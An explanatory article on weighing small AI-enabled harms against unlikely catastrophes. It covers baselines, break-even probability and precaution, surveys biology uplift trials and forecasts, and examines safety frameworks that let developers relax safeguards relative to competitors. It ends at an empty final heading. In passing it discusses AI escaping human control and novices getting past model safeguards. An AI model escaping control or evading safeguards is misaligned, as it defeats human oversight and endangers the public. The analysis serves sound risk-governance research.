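# Marginal harm and catastrophic risk from AI: how to weigh small added harms against unlikely disasters

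## Marginal harm, catastrophe and two ways of weighing them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can make existing harms somewhat worse, for example by helping a fraudster write more convincing messages or saving a hacker a few hours of work. Some researchers argue that AI could also contribute to a disaster that kills millions of people or ends civilisation. The evidence for these two claims differs in kind, because people can count frauds but have not yet observed an AI disaster of that size. Companies and governments still often have to act on both at once.

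Suppose a developer is about to release a model that tests show gives wrongdoers a little help. The model might also help someone cause a disaster, though this is unlikely. The developer could add a safeguard, such as close monitoring of users combined with a filter that blocks whole areas of science, but it would be expensive to run and would turn away honest customers. Whether the developer should add it depends on how one counts the small harm and how one accounts for a disaster whose probability nobody knows.

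### Added risk and the baseline

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adopts for AI a safety standard that defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm to people and its severity. **Absolute risk** is the total risk from all sources. **Marginal risk** is the part that one system adds compared with a stated **baseline**, such as the world without AI or the world with last year's models. **Uplift** is a narrower measure of how much better people do a harmful task with an AI system than without it. Experimenters can measure uplift with volunteers, but estimating marginal risk from it also requires knowing how many people would seriously attempt the task and how much damage they would do.

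In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They asked how much these models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Across seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and cyberattacks, they found that most past studies had not clearly established the marginal risk. This does not show that the marginal risk is zero. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with a baseline.

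Analysts who do make the comparison have to estimate the baseline first. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to use historical frequencies, past cases and expert review to estimate how each step of a harmful scenario would go without language models, and then estimate what the models add. This procedure works well for fraud or hacking, but less well for the risk of an AI system escaping human control. That could not happen without AI, so the marginal risk is the whole risk.

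The choice of baseline can change whether a rule permits a model's release. Suppose that 10 of every 100 attempts at some harmful task succeed when people have only a search engine. Five AI models then appear one after another, and each adds two successes per 100, so the success rate has doubled to 20 in 100 by the fifth. A developer's rule permits release if a model adds no more than three successes per 100. All five models pass if each is compared with what was available just before it, but only the first passes if the baseline is the search engine.

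*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger and names the two baselines. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, including competitors' models. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found them inconsistent about which one they use. A post-AI baseline is the right one for judging what withholding a single model would achieve, because wrongdoers could turn to other models instead. Judging how dangerous AI has become as a whole requires a pre-AI baseline. It is a mistake to treat a small gap between this year's model and last year's as evidence that the total danger is small.

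### Catastrophic and existential harm

**Tail risk** is the risk from the unlikely, extreme end of the range of possible outcomes. When that tail is heavy, it can dominate the average. **Catastrophic risk** is the risk of very large harm. Authors and laws set different thresholds for it, so the term is vague without a number. An **existential catastrophe** is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

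Catastrophe and extinction are easy to confuse. An event that killed a million people would be a catastrophe by almost any definition, yet humanity recovered from the Second World War, which killed tens of millions. An argument that AI could help cause a million deaths therefore needs further steps to show that AI could help cause extinction.

### Expected value and the break-even rule

The **expected value** of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 trillion therefore counts the same as a certain loss of $10 billion. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, note that governments normally decide this way, without giving extra weight to the dread of a large loss, because a government can absorb losses that would ruin a person. This reasoning works well for hijackings,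 but it is weaker for a disaster that the government itself might not survive.

To add deaths and dollars together, economists use the **value of a statistical life**, which is what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts the figure at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The example below uses the rounder $10 million.

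Suppose that a control costs C a year, prevents ordinary harm worth H a year, and cuts the yearly probability of a disaster of size L by an amount d. On expected value the control pays if

H + dL > C

and the **break-even probability**, the smallest cut in the probability of disaster that would justify the cost, is

d = (C − H) / L.

Suppose the developer's safeguard costs $10 billion a year and prevents $2 billion of ordinary harm. Counting only ordinary harm, it loses $8 billion a year. Suppose it also reduces the risk of a disaster that would kill one million people. At $10 million per life, L is $10 trillion. The safeguard is then worth its cost if it lowers the yearly probability of the disaster by at least $8 billion / $10 trillion = 0.0008, which is 0.08 percentage points, or one chance in 1,250. With the Department of Transportation's higher figure for a life, the threshold falls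 to about 0.056 percentage points.

The quantity d is the amount by which the control changes the probability of disaster, not the total probability. A high estimate of the danger therefore does not by itself support any particular control. Suppose a pessimist puts the probability of disaster at 1% a year and thinks the safeguard would remove a fiftieth of that. Her d is 0.02 percentage points, below the 0.08 needed to justify the safeguard, so she should reject it. An optimist who puts the probability at 0.2% a year and thinks the safeguard would halve it has a d of 0.1 points and should accept it. Anyone who puts the total probability below 0.08% a year should reject even a perfect safeguard with the same drawbacks.

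Counterterrorism analysts have worked this way for years because they also had no trustworthy probability to start from. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* applied a break-even analysis to a rule on travel documents at US land borders, because the available data and methods could not support an ordinary estimate of the rule's benefits. Stewart and Mueller did the same for defences against a repeat of the 11 September 2001 attacks. They multiplied the probability of a successful attack without the measure by the loss and by the share of the risk that the measure removes, then subtracted the measure's cost. In their notation, d is the attack probability times that share.

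A second barrier in front of the cockpit door costs $13.5 million a year for the whole US fleet and breaks even if terrorists would otherwise succeed once every 200 years, a 0.5% chance each year. The air marshal service costs $1.2 billion a year and breaks even only if more than two attacks a year would otherwise succeed. Both calculations concern the same feared event, but the measures differ in price and in how much each adds to existing defences. Stewart and Mueller concede that these defences overlap, so removing one may change how well the others work. Safeguards on an AI model will overlap in the same way.

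For hijackings, analysts could set L from the losses of 2001 and draw on trials in which trained attackers rushed the cockpit. The comparison is limited because they have no equivalent of either for an AI disaster. The break-even rule shows only how large the probability would have to be, and the decision maker must still judge whether a probability that large is believable.

That judgement gets harder as L grows. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, cutting its annual probability by one in ten million is enough to offset the same $8 billion shortfall. Probably no one could tell a cut that small from no cut at all, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the scenario is included. The price per life is also poorly supported here. It comes from what people pay to reduce small risks to their own lives, and applying it to the death of everyone is a large extrapolation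 that also leaves out people not yet born.

### Precaution and the worst case

Calculating an expected value requires probabilities, which are not always available. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes between risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, the possible outcomes and their probabilities are clear. Under uncertainty, we can list the outcomes but don't have precise probabilities for them. Under ignorance, even the list is incomplete. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* suggests that some problems raised by AI may be ones to which nobody can assign probabilities. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, gives runaway AI as an example of an unprecedented event whose likelihood analysts may be unable to quantify, and warns that leaving out such events could seriously skew a cost-benefit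 analysis.

The **precautionary principle** is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious threat before anyone knows its probability. Under the weak form, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. The Rio Declaration of 1992, which Ahteensuu (2022) considers probably the best-known formulation, states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Because this covers only cost-effective measures, a developer who accepts the weak form can still reject a safeguard as too expensive, but not on the ground that nobody has proved the disaster possible.

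Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, nobody may go ahead with an activity until they have shown that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, comes close to this by calling for precautionary measures and putting the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. Under the strong form, the developer may not release the model, with or without a safeguard, until they can show that it is safe. Critics reply, as in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, that such a principle forbids every option, including inaction.

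**Maximin** is the more exact rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, only a ranking of outcomes. The rule can be extreme. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the 5 has only a 1% chance of occurring. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore confines the rule to cases that meet four conditions: the probabilities are unavailable or very insecure, the decision makers care little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. People who expect AI to bring large medical or economic gains will not agree that the second condition is met.

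Applying maximin to the safeguard reveals an odder property. The table gives the yearly net cost in billions of dollars, after subtracting the $2 billion of prevented harm.

| | The safeguard averts a disaster | No disaster either way | Disaster either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the safeguard | 8 | 8 | 10,008 |
| Do without it | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The worst outcome with the safeguard is a disaster plus the cost of the failed safeguard, which is slightly worse than the disaster alone, so under maximin the developer should omit the safeguard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a treatment might save a dying lake or might only add to the damage. Maximin selects doing nothing there, and at least one defender of the rule accepts that as the cautious choice. A related rule, minimax regret, measures how far each option could fall short of the best one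 available in the same circumstances, and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Adding the safeguard can fall short by at most $8 billion and omitting it by at most $9,992 billion, so under this rule the developer should add it.

Maximin favours safety measures that rule out the disaster, but most safeguards only make it less likely. The rule therefore fits a complete halt better than a filter. Farber calls maximin "a blunt tool", especially where precaution is very expensive, and describes a softer variant that takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected results. The weight expresses how pessimistic the decision maker is, but the method doesn't determine it, so the variant replaces one unknown number with another.

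### Three questions for any case

*Which steps between the small harm and the disaster have evidence behind them?* A measured uplift is evidence about H. It is evidence about d only if further steps hold: somebody capable wants to cause the disaster, the AI's help removes the obstacle that was stopping them, defences fail, and the damage spreads to the scale feared. Each step may be plausible and still have no data behind it, and an argument that merely assumes these steps has not shown that small harms lead to large ones.

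An estimate of the probability of disaster may come from a historical frequency, a model, a survey of experts or one author's judgement, and these are not equally reliable. Forecasters mostly estimate the total probability, but deciding whether to adopt a control requires an estimate of how much it would change that probability.

*Who bears the burden of the control?* C combines burdens that fall on different people. A developer may pay to run a filter, researchers may have legitimate questions blocked, and patients may wait longer for a treatment without ever learning that the filter delayed it. Everyone benefits from a lower chance of disaster, including people in countries that had no say. A company that weighs its own costs against its own share of the benefit will therefore tend to spend too little. An authority may demand too much if it bears none of the burden.

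## AI help with biology: from a small measured effect to a feared pandemic

Biology makes a good first case because some researchers have tested how much AI systems help untrained people with biological tasks, and others have estimated the probability of an epidemic caused by humans. Many steps separate a chatbot's answer from a pandemic, and experimenters have tested only a few of them. The table lists those steps for a deliberate attack.

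| Step | What has to happen | What experimenters have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone wants to cause an epidemic | No direct test |
| Knowledge | They learn what the work involves | Volunteers with and without AI, at a computer |
| Laboratory skill | They can do the work by hand | Volunteers with and without AI, in a laboratory |
| Materials | They obtain supplies and somewhere to work | Left out of the laboratory trial |
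| Working agent | The pieces of work add up to something infectious | Separate pieces only, with a harmless stand-in |
| Release | They spread it before anyone stops them | Plans on paper only |
| Spread | It passes from person to person | No direct test |
| Failed response | Health authorities do not contain it | No direct test |

A careless amateur could start an outbreak by accident, so the first step, wanting to cause one, isn't always necessary. AI may help a great deal or not at all with the steps where its effect hasn't been tested.

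### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of laboratory skill so far. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, working towards stated goals without a teacher or written procedure. The models ran without safety filters, so the trial came close to measuring how much they could help if safeguards failed.

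The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing three core tasks that together stand in for making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

The interval is more informative than the ratio because it shows the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. There were only nine successes in total, so luck matters a lot. Two more in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

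Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the work turned out to be much harder than they had assumed. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be a rise to roughly 12%. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

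The trial does rule out very large effects. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety experiments should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend that researchers who find no significant difference then test whether the effect lies within limits set in advance. They give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. The interval in the laboratory trial ends well below five, so it is fair to say that mid-2025 models did not make these novices five times as likely to succeed, but the trial does not show that the models made no difference.

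Other measurements point towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that just missed the conventional threshold for significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps monitored. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and the chance of completing the core sequence by about 1.3. They also estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all with a typical task. Because this analysis was unplanned, it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, though it uses far more of the data.

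The participants' behaviour helps explain why the effect was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show hand movements. In a task that required choosing ingredients, the models often recommended the wrong ones. Heavy AI users did no better at cell culture than light users, and the AI group thought AI was less useful in the eighth week than in the second. Later models, and people who have learned to use them well, may do better.

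The organisers also supplied the laboratory and all the materials, and participants attempted the tasks separately rather than as one project. Both groups would presumably succeed less often if they had to obtain the materials and complete the whole project themselves, but the trial cannot show whether the ratio between their success rates would stay the same.

### Novices at a computer

AI made a much larger difference on biology problems that people could solve at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard questions and programming problems from eight sets of tests relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one task, either with AI or without it.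 Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

After statistical adjustment, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues say novices were 4.16 times more accurate with AI, but that figure is an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question while the novices had ample time, so the comparison may favour the novices.

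Both teams used models of roughly the same generation, so better AI does not explain why the two studies differ. Chance is also unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Zhang and colleagues' range, converted into ratios of accuracy, is about 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps with the laboratory trial's range for a typical task.

A more likely reason is that the laboratory work required more of the participants. In a written test, a participant can copy out the model's answer, and AI models working alone often outscored the people using them. Laboratory participants have to carry out the answer by hand, notice when something goes wrong and fix it. The scoring also differed, because Zhang and colleagues averaged over many separate questions, while the laboratory trial's main outcome required success at three hard tasks, so a participant who failed one counted the same as one who failed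 all three.

One result from the computer study fits this explanation. AI's advantage disappeared on a long virology design task for which the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper at the start. The average score was 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that, with the paper in hand, participants mainly had to read rather than search. If they are right, AI helped on other tasks largely by finding the right knowledge. The evidence is thin, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and some models refused to help with it.

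Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This matters for the break-even rule because a safeguard that novices easily get past cannot lower the probability of disaster by much.

### From laboratory skill to expected deaths

No experiment can measure how often better laboratory skill would lead to an epidemic, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. The largest such survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% when they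 assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

In another of the survey's scenarios, AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median estimate of the risk there was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% on the further assumptions that AI companies keep their most capable models closed and resistant to attempts to get round the safeguards, and that the law makes sellers of synthetic genetic material check their customers and orders. The 0.4% is therefore a fall from 1.25%, not from the earlier 1.5%, which belongs to a different scenario.

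The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points. Multiplying that by 100,000 deaths gives 1,200 expected deaths a year, or $12 billion at the $10 million per life used earlier. This is a minimum, because an epidemic must kill at least 100,000 people to count.

The spread of severities above that minimum can greatly change the expected death toll. Suppose that of every 100 such epidemics, 90 kill 100,000 people each, nine kill two million each and one kills 100 million. The average is then 1.27 million deaths per epidemic, and the same 1.2 points give about 15,000 expected deaths a year, nearly four-fifths of them from the worst epidemic.

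Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, offers an estimate in place of invented numbers. Righetti, who was also a senior author of the laboratory trial, considers only lone attackers and very small groups. He breaks the path to disaster into six quantities:

- how many people have a relevant background
- what share of them could make a virus
- what share the authorities would stop
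- what share would try in a given year
- what share of attacks would grow into an epidemic
- how many people would then die

He assumes an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. In his model, the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1% if AI crosses two thresholds. The first is that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza in a randomised trial. The second is that a panel of experts judges attack plans made with AI's help to be satisfactory. Expected deaths then rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the second figure. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model estimated a somewhat smaller rise in probability, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

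Judging by the laboratory trial, mid-2025 models probably did not cross the first of those thresholds. The top of the trial's interval corresponds to a success rate of about 17% with AI, about 11 points above the internet group, so a gain of 10 points is only just inside the interval. The trial's tasks were also easier than the real undertaking.

### What the forecasts rest on

Attacks with biological weapons have been so rare that forecasters have almost no historical frequency to start from. Their forecasts therefore rest on judgement, some of which researchers have checked against what later happened.

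In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the laboratory trial's results before learning them. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The 17 virologists, who presumably knew laboratory work best, were the least accurate, with median predictions of 30% for the internet group and 40% for the AI group.

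Forecasters overrated how much AI would help a beginner in the laboratory, but they underrated how fast it would improve at tests. Most respondents to the 2025 survey thought that AI would not match the top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

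That early success also casts doubt on the 1.5% forecast. Its condition was met in 2025, yet when Parry and colleagues later asked their own panel about an outbreak in 2028, the median forecast was 0.3%, even though their definition was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels were different, and some respondents may not have heard of the test result. Even so, the result seems to have hardly changed forecasts once it happened, although experts had raised theirs sharply when asked to imagine it. The fivefold jump from 0.3% to 1.5% is a weak basis for policy.

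The panel's members also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Disagreement is wider for more extreme outcomes. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of a 2022 forecasting tournament, compares the median superforecaster with the median biorisk expert. Their estimates differed about fourfold for the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens (0.8% against 3%) and a hundredfold for the chance of extinction (0.01% against 1%).

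Parry and colleagues told their panel the trial's results, and 65 members then forecast again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain from AI, they gave a median of 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success therefore roughly doubled the estimated risk, which makes sense if forecasters believe that other steps stop most would-be attackers.

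The next table combines three estimates of how much AI adds to the yearly probability with two assumptions about severity. The first row applies the trial's estimate of a 1.3-fold gain on the core sequence to the 0.3% baseline. This assumes that all of the baseline risk comes from people like the trial's novices and that AI affects only their laboratory skill.

| Basis for the estimate | Added probability per year | Expected deaths per year at 100,000 per epidemic | Expected deaths per year at 2.5 million per epidemic |
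|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold gain in the laboratory trial | 0.1 points | 100 | 2,500 |
| Parry and colleagues' panel, supposing a fivefold gain | 0.4 points | 400 | 10,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, supposing top virology scores | 1.2 points | 1,200 | 30,000 |

At $10 million a life, the smallest figure is worth $1 billion a year and the largest $300 billion. The developer's hypothetical safeguard had to make up a shortfall of $8 billion a year. If a typical epidemic kills 100,000 people, the safeguard can't make up that shortfall in the first two rows, even if it removes all of the added risk. If a typical epidemic kills 2.5 million, it makes up the shortfall in the first row as long as it removes about a third of the added risk. The assumption about severity therefore matters more here than the dispute over how much AI helps, and experiments with volunteers can't settle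 how severe an epidemic would be.

Unusually, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey also estimates how much controls would reduce the probability. It would fall from 1.25% to 0.4%, or 0.85 percentage points, which amounts to an expected saving of at least 850 lives or $8.5 billion a year. That estimate covers the whole package of controls, including closed models across the industry and a law on genetic material. One developer's filter would achieve an unknown part of that reduction, and less if people can switch to a competitor's model. The scenario also assumes that AI has already enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus, which is far more than the laboratory trial found.

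### What a developer now concludes

Anthropic (2026) uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns developing novel weapons, which takes rare expertise and judgement. In its summary of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but concludes that it has not reached CB-2.

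Treating a model as over a threshold is a decision about safeguards, and it does not require proof that people with the model succeed more often in a laboratory. The conclusion about CB-1 is compatible with the disappointing results of 2025, since it concerns a model more than a year newer and people with somewhat more training. But no randomised laboratory trial of a 2026 model appears to be public, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion against one.

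In June 2026 Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. By September it was treating Sonnet 5's successor, Sonnet 5.5, as having reached CB-1. Anthropic (2026) had also judged in June that a more powerful model, Claude Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, though it placed the model below CB-2.

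Well-resourced attackers differ from the novices in either experiment. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, so AI may help them more. But there are far fewer trained people than novices, and some could already do much of the work unaided. It is unclear how these considerations balance, and a trial of novices cannot show it.

The safeguards on Opus 5.5 are broader than those on Sonnet 5.5, and Anthropic says they also limit access to biology research capabilities with both good and harmful uses. This burdens researchers with legitimate questions, even though Anthropic has concluded that the model is below the higher threshold. The company is therefore acting on a danger it has not shown to exist, which is the weak form of precaution. Whether the safeguards are justified depends on how much research they block and how well they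 work against a determined attacker.

### The leap to a pandemic and the untested barrier

Critics of AI biorisk research complain that it moves too quickly from evidence of a little help to fear of a pandemic. This criticism partly applies to Zhang and colleagues. They conclude from computer tasks that people with limited experience can now do work that once required years of formal training, and that AI may be materially lowering a historical barrier to biological weapons. They acknowledge that nobody knows how their results carry over to a physical laboratory, and the other trial suggests that they carry over poorly. A score of 17% on difficult questions is evidence about the knowledge step, but it is little evidence about the six steps that follow.

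The complaint applies less to Righetti, who gives every step a number that readers can change. His multiplication is sound, but the result depends heavily on numbers that testing an AI model can't help estimate. For example, he assumes that fewer than one in a million capable people would try to make a virus in a given year. If the true share were ten times higher, the risk from the same AI would be about ten times higher too.

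Sceptics can also err by treating a step that nobody has tested as one that nobody can pass. The trial is too small to show that AI did not help novices in the laboratory and that practical skill will therefore keep protecting everyone, and some of its results count against that conclusion. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, which people normally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it alone. Five of the 76 people in that group completed the whole core sequence without AI. This result does not measure the marginal risk from AI, but it does suggest that laboratory skill is a weaker barrier than the phrase "tacit knowledge" implies, at least for people who already have a laboratory and supplies.

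Obtaining those supplies may be the main obstacle. If so, better laboratory coaching adds little for people who can't get them, and checking buyers of genetic material would help more than filtering chatbots. But experimenters have not measured how hard the supplies are to get or whether AI makes it easier, so sceptics who rely on this obstacle and worriers who ignore it are both guessing.

The experiments so far support a small added risk from novices using 2025 models. The case for costly safeguards depends on how deadly an epidemic might be and on what newer models can do, which a larger laboratory trial could at least help measure. Parry and colleagues' panel expects 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a repeat trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts could easily be wrong, because results within a single year have already surprised forecasters in both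 directions.

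## Safety rules that measure risk against competitors

The biology trials compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet. A company deciding how much to spend on safeguards may care more about how its model compares with those competitors already offer. If a rival's model gives the same dangerous help without safeguards, a wrongdoer can use that model instead, and the company's safeguards prevent little harm. By October 2025, at least six developers had put some version of this reasoning into their **safety frameworks**, the published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The reasoning came from an earlier debate about whether governments should restrict open-weight models.

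### A method for judging open models

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces the method to a policy brief that urged people to judge open models by their marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues turned this advice into six steps, based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. They wanted to explain why researchers kept drawing opposite conclusions from the same facts. For example, an open model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is already on the internet. Restricting the model would therefore remove little risk, while depriving researchers and small companies of a useful tool.

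The table shows the six steps with the two examples that Kapoor and colleagues worked through.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Name the threat and who is behind it | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups, targeting acquaintances or public figures |
| Describe the risk without open models | Attackers have long used automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping came first; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
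| Describe existing defences | Defenders run the same tools and pay people who report flaws | Platforms take down known images |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Users can tune a model to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use it |
| Ask how easily defences could adapt | AI also helps defenders find flaws | The models run on a phone, so stopping their spread is not feasible; acting against tailored models and distribution is |
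| State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | Models already released will stay in circulation |

They judged the marginal risk low in the first example and considerable in the second, so the method does not always lead to the conclusion that open models add little risk. The judgment about software flaws dates from February 2024 and depends on the assumption in the last row, which needs rechecking as models improve.

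The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took the same approach in July 2024, when it recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them (NTIA, 2024). It left open the option of restricting them later. According to the advocacy group Public Knowledge, the agency had found too little evidence to justify restrictions. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists what the monitoring would involve, including measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones.

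Measuring a model's risk against what is already available works differently for a company than for a government. A government that finds the same dangerous help elsewhere may be able to act against that source too, but a company can't restrict its rivals' models. Rivals may also respond to a company dropping a filter by dropping their own, whereas web search would be no more dangerous than before.

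### What the companies' clauses allowed

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the shift towards measuring risk against competitors in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

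OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, was the most detailed. If another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own required safeguards. It would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. These terms would still let a company lower its safeguards almost to the level of its least careful rival.

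Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

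The other four companies had vaguer rules. Google DeepMind might relax its security if a model was no more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft measured added capability against existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon referred to public research and existing tools, which might include rival models. Under Meta's rule, a model reached the critical threshold only if a disaster scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two models were equally dangerous, neither would reach the threshold, because the other could still cause the disaster. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the rule in practice.

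Safety regulation often compares products, but usually in the opposite way to a competitor clause, which takes the weakest rival as its reference point. One principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so standards rise as technology improves. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more people.

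### What a company would have to know

Before lowering its safeguards because of a rival's model, a company has to establish that the model has passed the danger threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably establish any of this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not determined whether its own model had passed the relevant threshold, and it knows far less about its rivals' models. Rivals may also keep some safeguards secret. The frameworks do not define words such as "meaningfully" in measurable terms.

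Mistakes in judging competitors are more likely to weaken a company's protection than to strengthen it. A company that overrates a rival's model or underrates the rival's safeguards may lower its own protection, while the opposite mistakes leave that protection in place. Competitive pressure makes the mistakes that lower protection more tempting.

Even with perfect information, total risk could rise. Deliberate misuse stays constant only if wrongdoers know about the rival's dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely. For example, a would-be attacker may use a famous model and never learn that an obscure one would help more.

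The argument is even weaker for accidents. If one chatbot gives harmful health advice, a second careless chatbot exposes more people to such advice. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, having both nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes. The argument works best when an informed attacker can choose between interchangeable tools. Kapoor and colleagues designed their method for deliberate misuse and explicitly excluded AI takeover, so it offers little support for applying the clauses to loss of control.

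### Anthropic's rewrite

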